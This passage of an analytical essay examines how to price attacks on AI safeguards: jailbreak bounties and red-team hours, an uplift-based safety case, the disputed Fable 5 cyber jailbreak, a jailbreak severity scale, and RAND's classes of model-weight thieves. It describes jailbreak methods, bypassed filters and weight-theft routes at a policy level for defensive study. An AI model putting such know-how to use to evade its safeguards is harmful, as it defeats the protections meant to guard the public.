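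The 3,700 hours spent in the February trial are the combined time of 339 people, or about 11 hours each, not the time one attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak. The trial lasted a week, so a winner working alone cannot have spent more than about 170 hours. Participants in the first trial averaged only 16 hours, so it doesn't show that one determined expert would fail after 3,000. A person who keeps going learns from each failure, which many people working separately for a day or two cannot do. But a crowd tries more kinds of attack.

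Attempts in the Fable 5 bounty averaged about 36 seconds, so many must have been quick tries. Participants had no programmatic access to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not go back a step after the safeguards blocked them. Most participants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, because Anthropic restricted access to the private competition on Fable 5 itself. None of the 2,000 submissions to that private competition succeeded.

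Anthropic's automated attacker, which could go back after a block, completed 57% of short cyber tasks on Opus 4.8 with its default safeguards, but only 5% on Fable 5. This is good evidence that the new safeguards are stronger, but it does not show how much an attacker would have to spend to break them.

### What an unclaimed reward shows

Schechter's argument that an unclaimed reward is evidence of security rests on a calculation by each potential attacker. Suppose an attempt costs c in time and equipment, succeeds with probability p, and earns a reward R if it succeeds. It is worth making if

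p × R > c, or equivalently R > c / p

The right-hand side, c / p, is the expected cost of one success. If everyone capable of an attack has made this calculation and nobody claims the reward, the expected cost is probably at least R. In *Bug Auctions*, Andy Ozment (2004) pointed out that this arrangement is best understood as an auction. The developer starts with a low reward and raises it until somebody reports a flaw. The final reward estimates the cost of finding that flaw.

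The argument holds only if enough skilled people know of the offer and can judge their chances. Someone who expects a 1% chance of winning $25,000 should spend no more than $250 trying. If the true chance is 20%, that person's decision to stay away makes the system look much stronger than it is. Paying only the first person to succeed discourages people further, since a rival may succeed before they do.

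Anthropic ran into this problem with its private Fable 5 competition. The task was so difficult that Anthropic continued the competition by paying red-teamers by the hour to keep them engaged. Hourly pay buys attempts that a prize would not have attracted, but the result is then a record of hours worked without success rather than a market price.

The reward must also exceed what other buyers would pay, and the finder must be able to report safely and trust the developer to pay. Otherwise, someone may find a flaw cheaply and sell it elsewhere, use it or say nothing, and the developer would see only an unclaimed reward.

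### Prices for passwords and software flaws

A prize works best as a measure when the difficulty of the task is known in advance. In 2018, the password-manager company 1Password ran a contest to crack randomly generated three-word passwords, protected by the same kind of deliberately slow calculation as its customers' passwords. From the results, it estimated that an attacker pays about $6 for every 2³² (4.3 billion) guesses. With a list of about 18,000 words, a three-word password has 5.8 trillion possibilities. Finding it takes half that many guesses on average, which costs about $4,000. A fourth random word multiplies the cost by 18,000, to about $73 million.

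The contest supplied a realistic price per guess, since contestants had to consider their own time as well as hardware and electricity. Multiplying that price by the number of guesses needed then gave the price of a larger search. Jailbreaking has no equivalent of a guess that always costs the same and removes the same share of the possibilities, so the price of breaking one safeguard is a poor guide to the price of breaking a stronger one.

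Brokers also advertise prices for unknown flaws in ordinary software. In September 2019, Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner, and up to $2 million for the iPhone equivalent. Its founder said the iPhone price was lower because iPhone exploits were flooding the market. By 2024, a rival broker, Crowdfense, was advertising $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits.

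If a buyer can reliably obtain a working exploit for $5 million, then breaking the phone costs that buyer no more than $5 million. But brokers' prices are maximum offers, not records of sales, and brokers choose their customers. The price also depends on how much governments want the exploit and whether the buyer gets it exclusively. A higher price may therefore mean that phones have become harder to break, or only that more buyers want to break them. The discoverer may also have spent far less to find the flaw than brokers offer for the exploit.

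### The dispute over AI jailbreak rewards

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of their safeguards against biological or chemical weapons. If Schechter's conditions held, an unclaimed reward would suggest that such a jailbreak costs at least that much to find. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that those conditions hold.

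They write that only Anthropic and OpenAI have any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a researcher must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid researchers from disclosing even repaired jailbreaks without its consent. OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, answers and findings. The agreements do not clearly allow a researcher to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Each developer also judges submissions by criteria researchers cannot see, and has a reason to play down a success that would embarrass it. Outside these programmes, researchers may be breaking a developer's usage policy just by testing its model.

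Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The lack of paid claims against Grok is therefore not evidence that it is secure. FAR.AI's automated search jailbroke it cheaply.

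Developers have good reason to demand temporary secrecy, since attackers could use a published jailbreak until the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but they want agreements that let researchers inform governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also propose public grading criteria, programmes that run all year, and eventually an independent organisation to receive and grade reports. Anthropic already has a more open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which requires no non-disclosure agreement. This channel meets the condition that reporting be safe, but it cannot reveal a price because it pays no reward.

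Nobody knows how many capable people the rules keep away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite mostly critical comments on the forum Hacker News about OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5, including one from someone interested in the area who found the agreement "a lot to ask". These comments show that some people are reluctant, but not how many or how skilled they are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also work in the field whose terms they want to improve. Still, the lower bound fails if even one person with a cheap attack stays away.

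Evidence from a bounty can become outdated quickly, as it did for Fable 5. As of June 5, the model's public bounty had produced only two narrow jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts. Anthropic released the model on June 9, and by June 12 the US government had moved to restrict it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. The restrictions ended on June 30, after Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as an alleged narrow jailbreak, so it does not contradict the bounty's finding of no universal jailbreak. But it shows that a narrow jailbreak can have serious consequences and that a bounty can miss some of them.

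People can also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. SecurityWeek's Kovacs reported on a researcher who publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Whoever settles such disputes also decides whether a reward remains unclaimed, and therefore what the lower bound is.

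### Converting hours into money

Participants in Anthropic's public trial of February 2025 received $55,000 in prizes for 3,700 hours of work, or about $15 an hour. If an attacker had to hire specialists at, say, $150 an hour, the same hours would cost $555,000. Many participants presumably came for the challenge or the reputation, which a criminal hiring people in secret cannot offer, so the prizes may greatly understate the cost of buying that much work. However, a well-chosen specialist might need fewer hours.

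Hours of human work also leave out computing. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. For GPT-6 Astra, it reported about 200,000 hours for one part of the search, counting only the computing for the model under attack. It also noted that its newer automated attackers achieve more with the same computing. These totals measure OpenAI's effort, and an attacker might find a jailbreak with much less computing or fail with more.

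None of the three units measures skill well. In FAR.AI's test, the expert's candidate jailbreaks worked far more often than the random ones, though running either costs about the same per attempt. Timm and colleagues found that the random search drew many techniques the expert left out, including some that barely helped or made an attack worse. The expert had learned which techniques to choose before the test began, and neither the dollar figures nor a count of hours accounts for that learning.

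The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the seven-hour one, but gives no estimate. Multiplying the experts' time by some factor would not give a reliable one, because a novice might never succeed alone, or might get a finished jailbreak from someone else and need only a few minutes to use it.

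## How can an attacker-cost estimate be used in a safety case?

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm the release might add. The price of a jailbreak or the number of expert hours it takes is not enough alone to determine this. Seven hours of work might deter someone acting on a whim, but not someone who has already spent three months on a plan. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer estimate how much the safeguards would slow down a person attempting serious harm, and then how many such people would give up before succeeding.

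The hypothetical developer runs an AI assistant that, without safeguards, could give a novice real help in causing large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold T, measured for example in deaths or financial damage per year. A novice is again someone with less than $30,000, and an "attempt" means spending more than two weeks trying to cause the harm.

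### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers the likely route to harm. Each red teamer then tries to get the requests answered, in any order. A grader scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). This produces a curve for each red teamer showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given time spent evading the safeguards. The developer combines these curves and extends them beyond the length of the test.

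The developer measures the effect of account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them, but lets them continue and adds a penalty to their recorded time. To set the size of the penalty, a second red team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers cannot try.

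The test also has to account for the developer updating its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests in one sitting, but a real novice would use it over several weeks, and an update might block it before they finished. During the test, the developer therefore runs the update every 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. Experts in the example judge that a novice could not benefit from more than three answers a day.

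The developer also needs a second type of curve, which gives a novice's chance of causing the harm after a given time spent on the attempt. Experts estimate one such curve for a world without the assistant and another for the assistant without safeguards. The red-team results then shift the latter to the right:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests made so far, Q is the number a novice makes per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. If a novice makes three requests a day, 60 requests take 20 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards for those requests adds 40 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 60 as they would have had on day 20 without safeguards.

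Whether the delay matters depends on how long novices persist. Experts estimate this too, as a distribution f(t) of the time that people would put into an attempt. Clymer and colleagues call it the willingness to pay, although the unit is time. The expected harm per year is then:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The number of attempts per year is a, and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The integral is the average chance of success across novices who give up at different times. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded assistant, subtracts the risk in a world without any assistant, and compares the difference, called the uplift, with T. (The paper's printed formula for the world without an assistant contains the curve for the unprotected one, apparently by mistake, since the text defines a separate curve for that case.)

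Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers make ten attempts a year and each success would cause $1 billion in damage. An attempt's average chance of success is 0.1% without the assistant, 1% with an unprotected assistant and 0.2% with a safeguarded one, so the expected damage is $10 million, $100 million and $20 million a year. Releasing the safeguarded assistant therefore adds $10 million a year, while releasing the unprotected one would add $90 million. A developer whose threshold for added damage is $15 million a year could release only the safeguarded version.

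### Responding within a month

Far more people can look for jailbreaks after a release than before it. The developer in the example therefore keeps its red team working throughout the deployment, gives it months to search, and lets it look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets as an attacker would. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

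Clymer and colleagues call the one-month response time arbitrary, but they test it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. The risk rises slowly because a novice with the jailbreak still needs weeks or months of work. With their example settings, the risk passes the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, so responding within a month is fast enough.

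The time margin this leaves depends on when the month starts. In one of the paper's claims, it starts when the developer identifies the rising risk, but a footnote includes the time needed to notice it. If the month starts at identification, the developer has about two months to discover the jailbreak, and a small group sharing it privately might keep it secret for longer. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract additional attempts. If a jailbreak let somebody cause large-scale harm within days, a month would be far too slow. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem.

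The developer also tries to keep jailbreaks too expensive for novices. It pays people who report them, and it buys them on black markets whenever they sell for less than a novice might conceivably spend. It then trains the model and filters to block what it has bought. This is close to Schechter's proposal to pay for flaws until no more are offered, except that the developer also competes with criminals.

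Buying jailbreaks works only if they are expensive to produce. A seller can sell copies to other people until the developer's repair takes effect, then sell the developer a new one. Two of the models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* cost under $300 each to jailbreak, about 1% of the novice's maximum budget. At that price, a developer offering thousands of dollars per jailbreak would be paying people to make more of them. It would do better to spend the money on stronger safeguards first.

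### The claims and the evidence for them

The safety case combines the measurements with a series of claims. Much of the evidence for these is expert judgement or the developer's own policy:

| Claim | Evidence in the example |
|---|---|
| The assistant can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one route | Experts' assessment of tests of the model's dangerous capabilities |
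| The test requests represent what novices would ask | Expert judgement |
| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones | They differ only in how often the updates run |
| Red-team members are more competent on average than novices, with comparable resources and good incentives | How the developer hires, pays and equips them |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | An argument that it would have neither the motive nor the reliability to deceive its testers |
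| The uplift model does not underestimate the risk | Expert judgement |
| The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within a month | The developer's policy |
| The safeguards stay in place | The developer's policy, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them |

The last claim depends on the unstated assumption that the model's weights are secure. If someone stole them, the red team's hours would no longer measure the effort an attacker needs.

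### Is the red team good enough?

In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer takes several steps to make the testers more effective than the attackers they stand in for. It hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pays them a bonus for every increase in the estimated risk, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. None of them may own shares in the company, since shareholders would gain from a release. Members of the public can also take part, but are paid only when they succeed.

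The rules of the test also favour the red team. Testers can start with the easiest requests, while a novice needs the answers in a particular order. Testers can submit an answer every five minutes and learn how good it was. A novice who relies on a wrong answer may not find out until the work fails, and could lose weeks.

All this makes it plausible that a tester does better than a typical novice working alone. But a novice can also use a jailbreak that somebody else has posted, so the red team has to keep up with everyone who looks for jailbreaks and shares them, which is much harder than beating the average novice. The red team is meant to do this by searching the internet and buying on black markets, but that works only for jailbreaks it can find or buy about as easily as an attacker can.

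The comparison also leaves out well-funded groups and trained specialists. Work that exhausts a novice may be trivial for an organisation with ten employees. The example deals with such attackers in its first claim, which is that the assistant gives dangerous help only to novices. If a new model could also help specialists, the developer would have to redo the argument for a different attacker, even if the safeguards were as effective as before.

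### How long would a novice persist?

The estimate of willingness rests on even less evidence. Large-scale attacks by lone novices are rare, so experts have few cases for judging how long such people would keep trying, and they cannot run an experiment to find out.

The result can be very sensitive to the answer. Suppose a novice has no chance of success until 60 days after the two-week minimum, and that a constant share of the remaining novices gives up each day. If novices continue for an average of 30 days beyond the minimum, about 13.5% of them last the 60 days. If the average is 15 days, 1.8% do. Two experts whose estimates of persistence differed by a factor of two would therefore disagree about risk by a factor of about seven, even if they both accepted all the hours the red team recorded.

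The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year. A well-known jailbreak might tempt people who would otherwise never have started, much as miners in Budish's model join whenever mining becomes profitable. The model could also overestimate the number of attempts, since the prospect of a ban or a report to the police may deter some people. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose values that err on the side of overestimating risk. However, doing this for every value could make the estimate alarming in every case, which would not help much in deciding what to release.

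They describe the result as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but still consider it better than no model. The developer may sometimes not need the uncertain parts. If getting answers past the safeguards takes a novice more time than the answers save, the novice is better off without the assistant. In the model, the curve with safeguards then never rises above the curve for a world without the assistant, so the uplift is zero or less no matter how many novices there are or how long they persist. This argument still needs a competent red team and a good estimate of the time saved, but it doesn't need a guess at how determined would-be mass murderers are.

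### The cost of carrying out the act

Getting an answer from the model is only one of an attacker's expenses. Someone who obtains instructions may still need equipment, skill and time to follow them. The uplift model includes this work in the curves for the chance of success. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, make it the basis of a separate measure:

expected harm = severity × probability that the user carries out the act, given the answer

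They assume that this probability falls as the act becomes more costly, where the cost includes expertise, equipment, time and legal obstacles. An AI model rated the cost and severity of each harmful request on five-point scales, and people checked the cost ratings.

Harmful requests to chatbots are mostly for help with things that are easy to do. In two large collections of real conversations, such requests had average cost ratings of 1.35 and 1.13 out of 5. Average ratings in four standard sets of test requests were about 1.5 times as high. A developer who relies on those tests may therefore learn more about rare and difficult acts than about common and easy ones.

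Chen and colleagues also found that models refuse most reliably when the act would be hard to carry out. Among requests of middling severity, one of OpenAI's open-weight models complied with about 34% of those rated easiest, 7% of those one step harder and none of the hardest. By their measure, models should instead refuse easy acts most reliably, because an easy act is more likely to happen than a difficult one of equal severity.

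The comparison at equal severity matters because difficult acts also tend to be more harmful, so a model that guarded against the worst outcomes would show a similar pattern overall. The practical conclusion still depends on the scales. A stabbing and a nuclear explosion differ by much more than a few points out of five, so a developer who multiplied a five-point severity rating by a probability could seriously underrate an unlikely catastrophe. The product is useful for spotting neglected requests but, unlike the uplift model, it does not estimate damage.

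Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation inside Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, by training a simple classifier to detect from its internal activity whether it was about to refuse. The refusal signal was much stronger for severe requests than for mild ones, but it did not rise steadily with cost. It was strong for the hardest acts, fairly strong for the easiest and weaker in between. This supports their view that the model does not track cost, but it fits less well with the finding that models are most lenient about the easiest acts.

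The results also show that the example safety case applies only narrowly. Clymer and colleagues say their method is hard to apply where a few requests are enough to cause significant harm. For the acts that people most often ask about, which take little effort, evading the safeguards may be the attacker's only real work, and the developer may have no time to respond.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

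The argument over the US government's restriction of Fable 5 in June 2026 was mostly about how much the jailbreak helped an attacker. Anthropic had also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers. Their prompts had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

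On the afternoon of June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had reviewed a demonstration and said that the vulnerabilities in it were minor, already known, and discoverable by other public models without a jailbreak. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic considered the order disproportionate.

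Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) supports this with a comparison. Three less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested, including Anthropic's small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, an attacker gained nothing by jailbreaking Fable 5 for this purpose. But Anthropic had a strong interest in that conclusion, and it does not explain how much direction it gave the weaker models. Finding a flaw is easier for a model that has been pointed towards it.

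Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) was more critical, but noted only that somebody had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days. That is compatible with Anthropic's account, because the company didn't deny that the Amazon technique worked. It argued that the technique only unlocked requests in a "safety margin", which are probably harmless but which its filters block as a precaution.

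Officials needed to know what the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do. An estimate of attacker cost would not have shown this, and there was no agreed way to measure it. The jailbreak would have been worthless to someone who could get the same result from Haiku, even if the Amazon researchers had needed only an hour. If it had exposed abilities that no other model had, it could have been alarming even if they had needed a month.

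The restrictions lasted 18 days. By the time they ended, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but caused more false alarms during ordinary coding. The 18 days fit within the one-month response period in the example safety case. However, the model was offline the whole time, while the example allows the developer to keep its assistant available during the repair.

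### Scoring severity instead of naming a price

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had begun to develop with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | Produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
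| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or almost as easy to find |

The sum of the four scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Evaluators can raise the result, for example if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or the developer had no quick way to block it, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically CJS-0.

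Ease of weaponization and discoverability are both forms of attacker cost, expressed as ratings instead of dollars or hours. Discoverability reflects what it takes to obtain the technique, and ease of weaponization reflects the work of then turning it into an attack. It makes sense to rate them separately because publication can suddenly eliminate the cost of discovery without making the technique any easier to use. FAR.AI's search costs relate mainly to discovery.

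Anthropic describes the levels as roughly logarithmic. If the scores on each axis are too, adding them is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, which makes sense because a powerful jailbreak that nobody can find does no damage. The scale then resembles an expected-harm calculation, with two axes for what the attacker gains and two for how likely an attack is. Its weakness is that someone has to assign the scores, and the developer of the jailbroken model has reason to choose low ones.

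Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, logging software that many other programs use. An estimated 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable when researchers discovered it in late 2021, according to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* It has the maximum score of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software vulnerabilities.

In the example, somebody jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell. If this had happened in December 2021, and no other tool could have found the flaw, the jailbreak would have given an attacker something valuable. Today, the same jailbreak would provide zero capability gain and be rated CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell. The jailbreak's value differs only because the attacker's alternatives have changed.

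A cost estimate should also account for those alternatives. A price alone, such as $14,200 per jailbreak, omits them, but the uplift model includes them by subtracting the risk that would exist without the assistant.

The scale applies only to jailbreaks that someone has already found, so it cannot replace a cost estimate in a safety case. A developer about to release a model may have no jailbreak to score and needs to know how soon one will appear. Severity ratings are more useful once a jailbreak has been found, for deciding how urgently to respond. Anthropic plans to use them this way, and says it will begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. Ferreira compares the Frontier Model Forum's rating system, which followed in November 2026, to CVSS.

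### Has a developer published such a safety case?

It is unclear whether any developer has published a safety case that depends on an estimate of attacker cost. Clymer and colleagues wrote their safety case for an imaginary company and used example numbers.

Anthropic's documents on Fable 5 contain some of what this argument needs. The company writes that its filters make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce", but gives no figure there. The model's system card comes closer by stating how many days of expert attack the safeguards should withstand. Anthropic has also promised round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks, which would help it respond in time. To complete the argument, it would have to say which attackers it has in mind, how long they would persist and how much expected harm it would accept.

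## Can the protection of model weights be stated as an attacker's budget?

The price of a jailbreak matters only as long as the developer controls the model. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without its filters, monitoring or account bans, and can retrain it to stop refusing. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US policy research organisation RAND (2024), sorts potential thieves into five classes and describes the security a developer would need against each. Each class has a budget, from $1,000 to $1 billion, which describes what the attacker can spend. The security levels can't be read as prices, because nobody has measured what it costs to break a system at each level.

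### Five classes of attacker

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they already have | Security level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack tools, but no access to the target | SL2 |
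| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100, including specialists in spying and physical break-ins | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications | SL4 |
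| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

OC stands for operational capacity and SL for security level. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" attackers in OC3 and below. RAND is more cautious about SL5, which requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most top-priority operations.

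SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice, such as prompt software updates and strong passwords. At SL3, few employees can reach the weights, and they must use software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At SL5, the developer keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies serving customers. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

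RAND has since applied the same classes to research know-how in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The report found that experts thought even OC1 attackers could feasibly use several routes, including exposed passwords and badly configured systems. These routes depend on the defender's mistakes, so a bigger budget helps an attacker little.

### How RAND set the levels

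RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The others included government security specialists, industry experts and two specialists in insider threats. From these interviews and published sources, RAND compiled 38 ways someone might steal model weights, ranging from guessing passwords to a military takeover. Most have real-world precedents.

The experts then rated each route's feasibility for each class on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Most commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or verbal answers, so RAND calls the published score a conceptual "center of mass" rather than an average. If a route scored above 1 for a class, the matching security level had to include measures against it. Eight routes scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so only SL4 and SL5 need to cover them. RAND adjusted the resulting lists in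 further rounds with the experts.

The experts assumed that the target was an average technology company with SL1 protection. They counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. Their scores therefore do not estimate what it would take to steal weights from a company at SL3 or SL4, and RAND did not hire anyone to attempt such a theft.

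A claim that a system meets SL3 has the form of a lower bound, since it means that ten professionals with $1 million would probably fail. But the evidence for it is expert judgement about a list of measures. The claim also doesn't imply that a theft would cost more than $1 million, because someone with better tools or a friend inside the company might succeed for much less.

The scores are for a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of a theft rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

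The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, argued about the details of SL3, and disagreed most about the top two levels, where the stakes are highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND suspects that its scores underestimate the threat, because most advanced state operations never become public.

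### What one more operation costs a state

RAND itself objects to measuring security by the cost of an attack, because attackers can reuse capabilities they already have. If it costs $500,000 to buy or develop a way of taking over the Chrome browser, a state that has already developed one can use it in another operation for much less.

The $10 million budget for OC4 covers only the operation itself, and the attacker already has the exploits, infrastructure and legal protection. The figure would not make sense otherwise. Spread over 100 people for a year, it comes to $100,000 each, including salaries. A single iPhone exploit would cost at least half of the budget at the prices the broker Crowdfense advertised in 2024. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 such operations a year.

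These earlier investments are large. RAND cites a budget of at least $3.7 billion for the US Defense Department's cyber operations in 2020, and estimates of $400 million to $800 million for North Korea. A state has already spent this money by the time it picks a target. Similarly, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* describes attackers who could do one long computation and then break each connection in about a minute.

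Using an existing tool still costs the attacker something, because the victim may discover it and have the flaw fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that an exploit is worth $5 million to a state's future operations and that using it once carries a 10% risk of exposure. The expected loss is then $500,000, on top of the cost of running the operation. To estimate the expected loss in a real case, a developer would need to know what tools the state owns, how likely it is to be caught, and what else it could do with them, all of which states keep secret.

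A government could also raise an attacker's expected cost by threatening to retaliate. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would most improve AI security, and a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by other states came first in importance. Deterrence works outside the protected system, like the legal risk Eisenberg faced at Mango Markets. A company cannot supply it alone and cannot easily count on it when estimating how safe its weights are.

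### Insiders

An insider may have almost no budget. RAND nevertheless places insiders in OC3, alongside teams with $1 million, because defending against either takes a comparable investment. The class therefore groups attackers partly by what the defender has to spend.

The money scale is hard to interpret because each class mixes insiders with outsiders. Each class is meant to include the abilities of those below it, but a disgruntled researcher with legitimate access to the weights and a team of ten skilled outsiders each have abilities the other lacks. For each attack route, RAND scores the most capable kind of attacker in the class. A developer at SL2 could stop a capable professional with a $10,000 budget and still lose its weights to an employee who spent nothing. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level.

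The bribe needed to recruit an insider is an incomplete measure of what an insider attack costs, even though bribes are part of the cost of corruption in a blockchain protocol. RAND's list also includes extortion and getting a spy hired. Someone acting out of anger or conviction might not want payment at all, and loyal employees may refuse any amount. The cost depends on which insider would help for the least money, and the company doesn't know who that is.

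Developers can require several people to authorise sensitive operations, as RAND calls for at SL3, so that a thief would have to recruit or deceive more than one person. Counting the people who must cooperate is more reliable than guessing how large a bribe they would take, though the Ronin attackers got all the keys they needed without persuading anyone to misbehave.

Reducing the number of people with access to the weights also helps, but the experts disagreed on how small that number should be. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless it falls to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or infeasible.

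Recent incidents also suggest that access can matter more than money. In April 2026, people claimed to have gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected users. A commentator quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) said the access had required little more than a contractor and a guess. Using a restricted model is much less serious than taking its weights, but an attacker's budget would be a poor measure of what the incident required. In October, the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The employee pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights.

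### Which attackers developers say they can resist

Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in the 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that developers acknowledge their protections would not stop the most capable states. Some were working towards stopping them, and others did not aim to. Anthropic, for instance, adopted a standard in May 2025 that was meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but not state programmes that specifically target the company. In RAND's terms, Anthropic was claiming to resist much of OC3 but not OC4.

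An incident in October 2026 tested part of Anthropic's defences. Cathedral, a security start-up founded a few months earlier, announced that its AI agents had broken into the company's internal systems in less than 12 hours. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the agents exploited flaws in business software from another supplier and reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic said that Cathedral had reached only a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, that its own monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

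The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives a fuller account of the dispute in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), based on the Washington Post's reporting. In its draft report, Cathedral described a severe gap between new attack methods and the defences around America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, had not fully followed Anthropic's bug bounty rules, and had not truthfully disclosed everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its data access to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report and said that the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

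Anthropic says that nobody reached its weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with its models. The intrusion therefore gives an upper bound on the cost of entering some business systems, but not on the cost of stealing the weights. Stolen messages might still help a weight thief learn whom to approach or which systems to target.

The 12 hours also leave out some of the effort. Anthropic says that Cathedral first spent several days trying unsuccessfully to break into Anthropic's own software. Cathedral had raised $160 million, so its researchers may have had tools and experience that an ordinary attacker would lack. Even if its agents found the path quickly, that doesn't place the operation in OC1. The ten minutes given for the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak similarly excluded the work of inventing it.

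### Copying a model through its public interface

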